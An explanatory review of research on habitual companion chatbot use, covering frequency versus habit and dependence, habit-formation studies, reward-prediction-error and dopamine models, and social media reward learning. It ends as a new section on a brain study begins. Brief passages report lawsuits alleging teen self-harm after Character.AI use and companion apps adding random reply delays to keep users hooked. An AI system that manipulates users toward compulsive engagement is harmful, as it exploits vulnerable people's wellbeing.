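# Habitual use of companion chatbots: frequency, routine, reward and repeated topics

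## What companion chatbots are and what is claimed about their habitual use

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for company, affection or emotional support. Users type or speak to it, and it answers in ordinary language. Over weeks or months, some users come to regard it as a friend or partner. Joseph Weizenbaum developed an early conversational program, ELIZA, in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. It did little more than rephrase what people typed, yet some of them felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it, according to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025). Present-day systems run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, and can discuss almost any subject the user raises.

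Much of the research concerns Replika, an app that launched in 2017. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that it grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. Users name their Replika, design its avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. They can talk to it by voice, and a memory feature carries some details from one conversation into the next.

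Character.AI, which opened in September 2022, instead lets users create their own chatbots and give them personalities, usually those of fictional figures or celebrities (Rupprechter, *The Character Code*, 2024). The same character can serve for role-play, comfort, story-writing or homework. On 12 October 2026, the company announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). The platform was still running then, but the company will wind it down if no workable bid arrives. CBS News reported that several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (*Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

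People also look for company in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers built for many tasks. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 people, about half of them Replika users and half ChatGPT users, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, while others used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Everyone in the survey had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so this overlap in use may be smaller among casual users. It has still caused some trouble for OpenAI, which withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and temporarily brought it back because so many users complained.

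A person's stated purpose for using a chatbot does not always show whether they see it as a companion. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot users to describe the relationship in their own words, and 51% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who gave entertainment as their main use, nearly 53% still described the chatbot in relational terms.

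### Frequency, duration, habit and dependence

"Heavy use" can refer to frequent use, long conversations, habit or dependence, and any of these can occur without the others. Interaction frequency is how often a person opens a conversation, and duration is how long each conversation lasts. A habit is a behaviour that a person has repeated in a situation until the situation triggers it with little deliberate decision. The trigger, or cue, may be a time of day, a place, a mood or a notification. Dependence is reliance that brings distress at separation, loss of control or harm to other parts of the person's life.

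Suppose a user called Ruth opens Replika eight times a day in spring, for about two minutes each time, mostly at the bus stop and just after waking. Often she is halfway through a greeting before she notices she has picked up the phone. When the phone breaks for a week, she reads the newspaper and hardly thinks of Replika. Her frequency is high and her duration is low, and she has a habit but isn't dependent. By autumn she has changed jobs and no longer waits for the bus. She talks to Replika once a week, on Sunday evening, for four hours. She plans these sessions, has twice cancelled dinner with her sister for them, and is miserable until Monday if there is an outage. She uses Replika far less often and has probably lost the habit, but she now shows signs of dependence.

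Ruth went from 56 conversations a week to one, but her total time more than doubled, from just under two hours a week to four. A researcher would see her use fall or rise depending on whether they counted conversations or minutes, and neither measure would show the cancelled dinners.

Research on companion chatbots often uses "frequency" for several different measures of use. Manoli and colleagues measured "usage frequency" in months since the person started and in average hours per week, neither of which counts how often anyone opens the app. Smith and colleagues discuss the number of conversational turns in a session under the heading of frequency, although this is closer to a measure of length. In a thesis on Character.AI, Rupprechter reports that people who used it for assistance or education averaged 15.5 minutes a day, the least of any group, and treats this as a sign of lower interaction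 frequency. They may well have opened it less often, but someone who asks six short homework questions a day would also have a low total.

Dependence has to be measured with its own questions. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, includes statements about feeling an urge to use the companion more and more, needing more use to get the same pleasure, spending longer with it than intended, and becoming "restless or troubled if prohibited" from using it. In spring, Ruth could have had her 56 conversations a week and still truthfully rejected every one of these statements.

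### The AI relationship process framework

Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026) bring the claims about habitual use together in a theoretical paper, *AI-RP*. It proposes the AI relationship process framework, an account of how a person comes to feel attached to a chatbot. The framework's four stages follow the order of a model in behavioural psychology in which a stimulus acts on an organism, the organism responds, and the response has consequences.

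The stimulus is the chatbot and its features. Rupprechter and colleagues list six features, two of which bear directly on repeated use. Chatbots are reciprocal, meaning they respond to what the user has said, which a television presenter cannot do. They are also symmetrical, meaning the user gets a reply to every message, which no human friend can promise.

In the framework, these features shape the user's perceptions in two ways. Human-like cues such as humour or emojis trigger automatic social reactions, while the user's knowledge that the chatbot is a machine counteracts them. Most people experience both at once, much as a person in virtual reality feels the drop below a crane while knowing there is none.

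Perceptions then guide communication, which Rupprechter and colleagues divide into four dimensions:

- Breadth is the range of topics the person discusses.
- Depth is how personal the talk is.
- Frequency, in their definition, is how often and for how long the person engages with the chatbot.
- Quality is whether the person addresses the chatbot as a tool or as a social partner. "Summarize the article" is machine talk; adding a name, a please and a thank-you makes it social talk.

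The four parts together make up communication, and any one of them can increase while another stays the same. For example, a programmer may thank ChatGPT warmly every day and never disclose anything private. The last stage is the outcome, which ranges from acquaintance to friendship, romance and lasting attachment.

The framework differs from earlier work in requiring researchers to measure what people do. Rupprechter and colleagues criticise a survey of Replika users that found a coefficient of .74 between interaction and attachment, where 1 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in one goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the other. The survey's measure of interaction included the statement "My Replika is like a friend", which already describes a bond, so both measures in effect captured the bond. The researchers report that the association drops to about .20 with indicators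 closer to behaviour. That is a good reason to prefer chat histories and usage logs to users' impressions.

Their treatment of frequency is a little disappointing. They ask for behavioural precision, but they combine how often and how long people use a chatbot into one dimension and suggest measuring it by time spent interacting. By that measure, Ruth's Sunday sessions count as more frequent than her eight daily greetings because they take more time.

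Rupprechter and colleagues propose the framework without new data and ask other researchers to test its components and their order. They acknowledge that growing attachment might change how people perceive a chatbot and communicate with it. If so, a person may talk to Replika often because they are already attached to it, and a correlation between frequent use and closeness won't show which came first. They also say that frequency alone doesn't determine closeness, since some people talk often but superficially and others find a brief exchange meaningful.

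### Three claims and their sources

In a short passage on frequency, *AI-RP* makes three claims about people who use a chatbot often: their conversations become a habit tied to daily routine, bring a "dopamine hit" that may keep them coming back, and tend to return to familiar topics instead of moving on to new ones. It cites a source for each claim, but the sources are of quite different kinds.

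Rupprechter and colleagues cite a longitudinal study of people with chatbot relationships, by Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg, to support the idea that conversations settle into everyday routines. That is the right kind of evidence, however strong or weak it is. They also say that the chatbot "may become a habitual interaction partner", but for this they cite Ouellette and Wood's *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (1998), a review of everyday behaviour that predates Replika by nineteen years. The step from one claim to the other is easy to miss because "routine" and "habit" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Someone who considers each night at ten whether to read or talk to Replika, and always chooses Replika, has a routine. Whether they also have a habit depends on how much they still deliberate, which a count of conversations can't show.

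The claim about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that plays a part in learning from reward, rests on chatbot users' own descriptions. Rupprechter and colleagues report that some users describe habitual engagement as triggering a "dopamine hit". They take the phrase from Rupprechter and Dienlin's *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots* (2025), which surveyed 550 participants in 64 countries and also analysed qualitative material. (A later version has a sample of 598.) People who speak of a dopamine hit are reporting, in terms borrowed from popular neuroscience, that something felt good or compelling. Their reports may be sincere, but they are not measurements of dopamine, because people cannot sense their own dopamine levels.

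The passage states only that some users describe it this way and that the feeling "may motivate continued interaction". The stronger claim, that reward learning involving dopamine drives frequent use, goes well beyond what the survey could support.

Of the three claims, the one about topics is stated most confidently, and its source is the least related to chatbots. Rupprechter and colleagues write that frequent exchanges "do not necessarily expand conversational breadth but often revisit familiar topics", and that this repetition reinforces closeness. They compare this with close human relationships and cite Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on strong and weak ties between people.

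Their discussion of breadth, a page earlier, is less one-sided. They write that some users narrow their range of topics as they grow familiar with the chatbot, again citing Granovetter, and that others widen it as trust grows, citing the chatbot study by Skjuve and colleagues. They do have some chatbot evidence that people ask a new chatbot about its abilities and features and then lose interest in the subject. But a user who drops that topic may be taking up several others.

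The human pattern may not carry over to chatbots. Old friends can go over the same few subjects partly because they share so much besides talk, such as meals, errands and children. Smith and colleagues point out that a relationship with a chatbot consists entirely of conversation. They also describe Replika users who complained of having to repeat themselves because the chatbot had forgotten their names, interests and preferences. Repeated topics in a transcript might therefore reflect either closeness or the chatbot's poor memory, and a study of human relationships could not show which.

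All three claims are plausible, but each lacks evidence from people who use chatbots. To support the habit claim, researchers need to show that familiar situations trigger conversations with little deliberation. For the dopamine claim, they need to measure a brain response, or at least test whether behaviour follows the pattern that reward learning predicts. Testing the claim about topics requires conversation records that show both how often the same users chat and how wide a range of topics they discuss over time.

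Such evidence is harder to find than one might expect from the number of publications. Smith and colleagues warn that most studies in the area rely on small convenience samples or self-selected users. People who answer a call for Replika enthusiasts are unlikely to resemble those who tried it for a week and left. Most research also studies users at a single point in time, according to RC Trust's *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026), a notice of a review by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter. This limits what the research can show about how a habit forms.

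The available evidence includes theories of habit and reward, as well as brain measurements, surveys, usage records and users' own accounts. Researchers have also followed the same people over months, run randomised trials, tested individual product features and analysed records of real conversations.

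## How repeated behaviour becomes a habit

People act out of habit in response to cues that were present when they acted that way before, as Neal, Wood and Quinn explain in *Habits* (2006). Repetition strengthens the link between cue and action, which can be strong in one place and absent in another.

Suppose a man called Anil gets into bed one night, can't sleep and decides to try Replika. Getting into bed is the cue, opening the app is the response, and feeling less alone is the reward. The next night, in the same bed with the same phone beside him, he thinks of the app a little sooner. He still decides whether to open it, and on some nights he picks up a novel instead. If he keeps choosing Replika, getting into bed may eventually prompt him to open the app before he has considered whether he wants to talk.

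Anil no longer decides to start, but he may still have a purpose. Ouellette and Wood point out that habitual acts can be intentional, because intentions become broader with practice. A child learning to use the telephone thinks about holding the receiver to the ear, while an adult just wants to know who is calling. Anil could truthfully say that he talks to Replika to wind down, even if he had not thought about that purpose that evening.

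On their account, many everyday routines consist of short automatic stretches with moments of conscious control in between. A chatbot conversation needs a lot of conscious control, because Anil has to read each reply and compose an answer however often he has done it before. If he has a habit, it is most likely opening the app.

How much reward contributes to habit formation is less clear. The psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that repetition builds a habit only when a reward follows. In a doctoral thesis, Judah (2015) found that repetition was more strongly associated with automaticity when people experienced the behaviour as rewarding. Favourable attitudes to the behaviour's outcomes did not predict automaticity. This suggests that Anil may be more likely to form a habit around conversations he enjoys than around ones he only thinks are good for him. A habit can also outlast its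 reward, as when a bad habit began with an outcome the person no longer values.

### When past behaviour predicts better than intention

Ouellette and Wood pooled the results of 64 studies in a meta-analysis to find out when people repeat a behaviour out of habit and when they follow a conscious plan. Researchers in these studies typically asked people how often they had done something and whether they intended to do it again, then checked what they went on to do.

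The main comparison was between things people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, attending class or drinking milk, and things they do once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as giving blood, voting or getting a flu shot. The figures below show how well past behaviour and intention each predicted future behaviour, with the other held constant. They are on the same standardised scale as the coefficients from the Replika survey described earlier.

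| Type of behaviour | Past behaviour | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly, stable setting | .45 | .27 |
| Once or twice a year, unstable setting | .12 | .62 |

What people did last month predicts whether they will wear a seat belt next month better than their plans do, while plans are the better predictor for flu shots. Ouellette and Wood attribute this to repetition in a stable setting, which lets the setting itself trigger the act, so that it depends less on the person's plans. Frequency alone wouldn't be enough, because someone who opens a chatbot five times a day, each time in a different place and mood, doesn't repeatedly pair the action with the same cue.

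The meta-analysis can't show how much frequency and stability each contribute. Behaviours that people could perform often also tended to have stable settings (r = .76), so the researchers combined the two into one category. They also inferred automaticity from the pattern of prediction rather than measuring it.

The psychologist Icek Ajzen argued in 1987 that pointing to past behaviour explains little, as when someone says that people are on time because they tend to be punctual. Ouellette and Wood reply that past behaviour still predicted future behaviour in 11 of 13 studies after researchers had allowed for intention. They add that it also did so in the smaller number of studies that allowed for attitudes and social pressure.

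That answers part of the objection, but an unmeasured cause could still produce the repetition. Anil might decide afresh every night to open Replika because he is lonely. His past use would then predict his future use very well, even though he had no habit.

### How long a habit takes to form

*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) tracked habits as they developed. Its 96 volunteers were mostly postgraduates, with an average age of 27. Each chose a healthy eating, drinking or exercise behaviour that they didn't already do and attached it to an event that happened once a day. One example was running for 15 minutes before dinner.

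The volunteers tried to do this every day for 84 days. The researchers asked them to log on daily, report whether they had done it and rate seven statements about how automatic it felt, such as "I do without thinking". The ratings added up to an automaticity score between 0 and 42.

For many participants, the score rose quickly and then levelled off. Among the 39 whose scores fitted this pattern well, the median time to reach 95% of their own plateau was 66 days. The middle half took between 39 and 102 days, and the full range was 18 to 254. The longest times are projections, since the study lasted only 84 days. Exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 65 for eating and 59 for drinking, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Missing a single day lowered the score by an average of 0.29 points and had no lasting effect.

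The well-known figure of 66 days is the median for only 39 of the study's 96 volunteers. Fourteen dropped out, and the expected curve fitted poorly or not at all for another 43. Of those 43, eight showed no increase in automaticity, and four levelled off too low for the researchers to call the result a habit. For some others, automaticity was still rising when the study ended. The median therefore describes people who formed a habit along the expected curve, all of whom had chosen the behaviour and wanted the habit.

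In *The Shape of Habits*, De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned a replication with 800 participants in four countries and proposed testing an S-shaped curve, in which automaticity hardly changes at first and then climbs steeply. Dienes (2023) published the reviews of this plan in *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed*. One reviewer, Wendy Wood, co-author of the 1998 meta-analysis, called the original results unstable because the study had so few participants. She also wondered whether people would have formed the same habits without a daily questionnaire to remind them. Another reviewer, Benjamin Gardner, was more comfortable with the estimate and mentioned a 2021 study that put the peak at 59 days.

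Dienes added that a questionnaire has a maximum score, so a rising curve of ratings must eventually flatten, whatever is happening to the habit. The concern is fair, although only seven people in the original study reached the maximum of 42.

A later review of health habits, reported by Gizmodo, found that habits took a median of 59 to 66 days to form but a mean of 106 to 154, with individual times ranging from 4 to 335 days. The means are higher because a minority of people take a very long time. Only four of the review's 20 studies reported formation times, according to Silicon Canals. Sixty-six days is a reasonable estimate of the typical time, but individual times vary too widely for it to predict well how long any one person will take.

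Automaticity can also decline. In *What Makes a Habit?*, Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) reanalysed monthly surveys of 254 people over six months of the COVID-19 pandemic and found two trajectories, one in which habits formed and one in which they weakened.

### The habit curve and month-long studies

A simplified version of the curve that Lally and colleagues fitted, starting from no automaticity at all, is:

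A(t) = a(1 − e^(−kt))

Here A(t) is automaticity after t days, a is the plateau, e is the constant 2.718, and k is the rate at which the person approaches the plateau. Each day closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the plateau, so early days add more than later ones.

The median of 66 days gives a value for k. A person reaches 95% of the plateau when e^(−kt) has fallen to 0.05, which happens when kt is about 3. Dividing 3 by 66 gives a k of about 0.045 a day. (The median rate in the study was 0.042, slightly lower because the full version of the curve lets people start above zero.)

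After 20 daily repetitions, kt is 0.9 and e^(−0.9) is about 0.41, so automaticity has reached 59% of the plateau, or roughly 60%. The first day alone adds more than 4% of the plateau, while the sixty-first adds about 0.3%. The same calculation for the fastest and slowest participants gives very different results:

| Days to reach 95% of plateau | After 20 days | After 28 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
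| 18 (fastest) | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 66 (median) | 60% | 72% | 98% |
| 254 (slowest) | 21% | 28% | 63% |

After 20 days, the typical successful participant would score 21 out of 42, which is 60% of the median plateau of 35. A score of 21 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, on average, that one acts automatically. Lally and colleagues did not count a plateau below 21 as a habit, so this participant would only just meet their threshold.

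The t in the equation counts days, and it equals the number of repetitions only if the person acts once every day. Twenty conversations, one each weekday, take about four weeks. Twenty conversations in one weekend would presumably do much less to form a habit, but the curve can't show how much less.

Several chatbot studies last about a month, such as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. If chatbot habits form at the same pace as health habits, the typical person would be 72% of the way to the plateau by then, with others anywhere from 28% to 99%. An average taken at four weeks would therefore combine people at very different stages of forming a habit. Even if such a study found no habit, there could still be one at six months.

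Chatbot use may well become habitual at a different pace from drinking a bottle of water with lunch, but it is hard to say whether faster or slower. A conversation is probably more enjoyable, which should help, but it is also more complex, which may slow habit formation. Trials in which people are asked to use a chatbot daily, but not at a fixed time or place, also omit the stable cue that habit formation depends on.

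### Three tests of habit

The easiest test is self-reported automaticity. Anil could rate the same seven statements, including "I start doing it before I realize I'm doing it". The researcher would have to make clear that "it" means opening Replika, not the conversation that follows. De Wit and colleagues planned to ask participants whether they took the statements to mean starting the behaviour or carrying it out. One statement is that the behaviour would be hard to resist, and another is that not doing it would take effort. Someone dependent on a chatbot could agree strongly with both while planning every conversation hours ahead, so a high total score could partly reflect dependence rather than automaticity.

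Habits depend on cues, so a change of situation can help show whether a behaviour is habitual. Suppose Anil spends a week sleeping on his brother's sofa, with his phone charging in the kitchen. If his nightly Replika conversation is a habit tied to his own bed, he may hardly think of it. If he wants the conversation enough to get up and fetch the phone, habit is a poor explanation. Ruth, the Replika user who greeted her chatbot at the bus stop, gave up those greetings when she stopped taking the bus.

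The result is harder to interpret if the cue is a mood. Anil might still feel lonely at his brother's flat, or his brother's company might relieve his loneliness for the week. Notifications cause a similar problem because they arrive wherever he takes his phone.

A third test is whether the behaviour persists after its outcome has lost its value. In the laboratory, researchers train people to perform an action for a reward such as food, let them eat until they no longer want any, and see whether they still perform the action. For Anil, the equivalent might be an update that makes Replika so dull that he no longer enjoys talking to it. If he still finds himself opening the app at bedtime, glancing at the greeting and closing it, that is good evidence of habit. If he stops at once, he was probably opening it for the conversation. Only the first few nights are informative, because every dull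 conversation after that gives him a new reason to stop.

This is the strictest of the tests, but it hasn't worked well in people. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* describes an attempt to build habits through extended training on phone apps. The researchers found no robust differences between groups in whether people kept responding after the outcome lost its value, and they question whether the test is a definitive measure of habit. Anil may still have had a habit, even though he stopped opening a chatbot he had come to dislike.

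### Habit strength among chatbot users

Yang, Tavares and Oliveira (2024), in *A New Research Model for Artificial Intelligence–Based Well-Being Chatbot Engagement*, measured habit with a separate set of questions. They surveyed 256 adults in China who had used well-being chatbots, which offer therapy-style help, companionship or both. The results therefore concern emotional support, including companionship, rather than task use. The respondents were young and highly educated, and 73% were women.

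In Yang and colleagues' study, participants' average habit score was 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the neutral midpoint of 4. Habit made a small contribution when the researchers used several factors together to predict how much people engaged with the chatbot. Its coefficient was .154, about a third of the coefficient for intention (.464) and also smaller than that for trust (.253).

This looks more like the pattern for flu shots than the one for seat belts, which is surprising for an app that people can open at any hour. The comparison is loose because the 1998 analysis used past frequency instead of a habit scale and measured behaviour later, while Yang and colleagues measured habit, intention and engagement at one time in a single questionnaire. Answers about habit and engagement also overlapped heavily, with a ratio of .80 on a measure where .90 would have meant that the questions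 failed to separate the two. Users who described their use as habitual also reported more engagement, but the survey can't show that the habit came first.

Many users may not stay long enough to form a habit. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis in which mental health apps kept an average of only 3.9% of their users for 15 days. Even with daily use, automaticity on the median person's curve would have reached only about half its plateau by day 15.

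Other studies measure something close to habit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measures routine by asking Character.AI users, in a questionnaire, whether chatting is part of their everyday activity. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* records how many days a week people use a chatbot for company. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* measures dependence with eight questions, which cover consulting a chatbot compulsively and having difficulty functioning without one.

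Frequent use is easily mistaken for habit. *ChatGPT as a self-regulated learning support tool in thesis writing*, which concerns task use, compared 303 postgraduates by how often they used ChatGPT. Daily users scored 4.12 for managing their own learning and occasional users 3.32. The researchers concluded that "more habitual engagement" went together with stronger self-regulation, but they had measured only frequency. A student who opens ChatGPT every day to meet a thesis deadline may be making a deliberate choice each time.

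In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether Replika was more "habit-forming" than word games by checking whether participants kept using them after a three-week trial. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is decent evidence against three weeks of daily conversation being enough to form a habit in most people. But continued use is an imperfect measure of habit, since people can continue without having a habit or stop despite having formed one. During the trial, participants received reminders and could earn bonuses for taking part on more days. If the reminders had become the cue for a habit, participants lost that cue when the trial ended.

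## Reward, dopamine and what brain studies of chatbot users have measured

A person has to repeat a conversation many times before a cue can trigger it automatically, and the usual explanation for the repetition is reward. Reinforcement is the process by which a rewarding outcome makes the behaviour before it more likely. The claim that dopamine keeps people talking to chatbots combines the idea that chatbot use follows the pattern of reward learning with the idea that dopamine produces this pattern in the brain. Researchers can test these two ideas separately.

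### How expectations follow rewards

The simplest model of reward learning is a single equation:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the reward a person expects, r is the reward they receive, and the difference r − V is the reward prediction error. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each experience moves the expectation. The arrow means that the result replaces the old value of V.

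In this example, each pleasant reply gives Anil, the man who opens Replika in bed, a reward of 1. He is new to the app and expects nothing, so V starts at 0. With α at 0.2, the first pleasant reply produces an error of 1 and raises V to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises V to 0.36, and the third produces an error of 0.64. Each reply reduces the error by a fifth, so by the twentieth Anil gets almost exactly what he expects.

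If the replies instead please him only half the time, at random, and a flat reply counts as 0, his expectation climbs to about 0.5 and then fluctuates around it. Each good reply is better than he expected and each flat one is worse, however long he has used the app. The table shows the errors for both versions of the chatbot, with averages for the unpredictable one.

| Reply | Always pleasant: error | Pleasant half the time: error after a good reply | Pleasant half the time: error after a flat reply |
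|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 3rd | 0.64 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 10th | 0.13 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 20th | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.49 |

Anil can still be interested in the reliable chatbot when the error is near zero. He has stopped learning, but he still expects a reward of nearly 1, twice what he would expect from the unpredictable chatbot. If he chose only by expected reward, he would choose the reliable one.

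An older finding in rats shows why psychologists focus on errors in predicting reward, not just the reward itself. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a rat that has learned that a light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and food still follows, the rat does not learn that the sound predicts food, because the light already predicts it completely and there is no error to learn from.

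### What dopamine neurons respond to

Schultz and colleagues argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal this kind of error. Their main evidence came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys learning to touch a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the monkey received its reward, such as a drop of fruit juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, they fired below their resting rate at the moment it was due.

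The simple equation can't explain why the burst moves from the juice to the light, because it treats each trial as a single event. Schultz and colleagues used a version that follows the trial from moment to moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

The error at moment t is δ(t), and V(t) is the total reward expected from that moment on. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count slightly less.

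A notification on Anil's phone can play the same role as the light. It arrives without warning, and a pleasant message worth 1 reliably follows when he opens the app. Once he has learned this, his expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 when the phone buzzes, an error of 1 if we ignore the discount. When he reads the message, he receives the 1 he expected, so the error is 0. If the app won't load, the error is −1. If dopamine works the same way in chatbot users as in these monkeys, an experienced user's dopamine burst should come with the notification rather than the conversation.

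That assumption is very uncertain, because the monkeys were working for food and juice over a second or two, while a chatbot conversation may last an hour and has no single moment of reward. Neurons in the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex also signal prediction errors, according to a later review, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015). Even a clear error signal in a chatbot user's brain would therefore not have to come from dopamine neurons.

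### Liking and wanting

The leading scientific view was once that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this until experiments on rats changed their minds.

Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so the experiments used these expressions to measure pleasure. Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of the brain most involved in reward, the rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution was put in their mouths.

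Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting, the drive to seek a reward, but not for liking, the pleasure of having it. In studies of people, suppressing dopamine lowers how much they say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

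Their theory of addiction adds that people can come to want a drug more without liking it more. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to cues associated with the drug, and this sensitisation can last for years after they stop. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

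Schultz and colleagues propose that an animal learns what to expect through dopamine, while Robinson and Berridge propose that dopamine makes a cue attractive at the moment the animal meets it. Neither account treats dopamine as pleasure, so the good feeling that some chatbot users call a "dopamine hit" is probably the part of the experience that dopamine explains least.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* disputes that wanting separates so easily from liking. It argues that people normally want things because of their reward value, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system, as with cocaine or amphetamine. Using Replika involves no such drug, so on this view Anil's desire to open it should normally depend on how much he enjoys it.

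Robinson and Berridge also proposed their theory for drugs. They now believe that some people become sensitised to a behaviour without any drug, and they cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers react unusually strongly to gambling cues. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots, which did not find enough evidence to establish a distinct behavioural addiction. Sensitised wanting could still occur in some chatbot users, but so far this is an extrapolation from drugs and gambling.

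### Whether reliable replies can keep people coming back

According to a popular argument, chatbots hook people through unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do. An article in Scientific American reports that companion apps introduce random delays before they reply, and that brain research shows this kind of inconsistent reward keeps people hooked.

However, chatbots are also known for their consistency. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, calls them a "highly stable source of interaction and validation", without the changing moods and competing demands of a human partner. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable belongs in the "always pleasant" column of the table. The user's prediction errors should shrink almost to nothing, along with any dopamine response to the chatbot's replies.

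Reward learning can still explain why Anil keeps opening such a chatbot. He has learned to expect something good and keeps getting it, like someone who returns to a reliable café. It is harder to explain why his use would keep growing, or why each reply would keep giving him a fresh "hit". For either to happen, the reward would have to vary or his wanting would have to grow on its own.

Some replies are funny and others miss the point, so their value varies. If Anil's replies were worth 0.8 or 1.2 at random, his prediction errors would settle at about 0.2 in either direction, smaller than with the coin-toss chatbot but never zero. Random delays could have a similar effect, because Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons respond when the timing of a reward is uncertain, even if its size is predictable. A kind reply may also be worth more to Anil after a bad day.

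However, persistent prediction errors are not enough to make someone come back more often. In the simple equation, the positive and negative errors cancel out over time, and the coin-toss chatbot has half the expected value of the reliable one. The slot-machine argument also depends on uncertainty itself being attractive. Robinson and Berridge report evidence for this in rats, which were attracted more strongly to a cue followed by a reward half the time than to one always followed by a reward. It is not known whether people respond this way to a chatbot's replies.

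Sensitised wanting, the alternative explanation, could occur even if the replies were perfectly predictable. If variation attracted Anil, he should feel less drawn to the chatbot after the company made it more uniform. If his wanting had become sensitised, he might feel just as drawn to it, even though he enjoyed it no more than before. Trials that ask people about liking and wanting separately can begin to distinguish the two explanations.

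### Likes on social media as a model

The closest large study of reward learning in everyday online behaviour is about social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening. It treated likes as a reward for posting, like the food a rat gets for pressing a lever.

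Their model describes how long a person waits before posting again. Posting takes effort, and posting in quick succession takes more. But a person who waits misses the likes that another post would have brought. People who have been getting more likes miss more by waiting, so the model predicts that they will post sooner.

On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's recent rate of reward was high for them. On the forums it was between 8% and 18% shorter. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posted at a steady average pace. The timing of the other users' posts showed little sign of reward learning.

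These records alone could not show that likes caused the change, so the researchers also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people posted memes as often as they wished and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Receiving fewer likes modestly slowed their posting. They waited about 11% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

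None of this work measured dopamine. The model draws on a theory that the average level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward. That average level is different from the brief bursts in Schultz's monkeys. Lindström and colleagues say their behavioural findings "cannot speak to the neurobiological basis" of reward learning on social media.

The model also fits chatbots less well than it fits Instagram. Likes come from other people, vary from post to post and are easy to count. A chatbot answers every message, and researchers have no ready-made measure of how rewarding each answer was. Effort and reward are also harder to separate in a chatbot conversation. An Instagram user posts first and gets likes later, but Anil may enjoy typing out his troubles as much as reading the response.

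The same method could be applied to chatbot use, even if the results don't carry over. A researcher could ask users to rate each conversation, then check whether they return sooner after one they rated above their recent average. This would test for reward learning without a brain scanner.

Including habit in the same model would be wise. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with a tendency to post at one's usual pace regardless of likes, and they outperformed the earlier model by Lindström and colleagues. People who posted more often gave slightly more weight to their usual pace. If chatbot users were similar, the most frequent users would be somewhat less responsive to how rewarding their latest conversations had been,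 which is nearly the opposite of the popular view. However, Turner and colleagues inferred habit only from regular timing, so a routine that someone chooses anew each day would also count as habit.

### Brain structure and chatbot use in 222 students

*Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) is the brain study that comes closest to companion use. It combined structural MRI scans with a survey of 222 university students in China, with an average age of 21. The study covered conversational AI in general, with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples, not dedicated companion apps.

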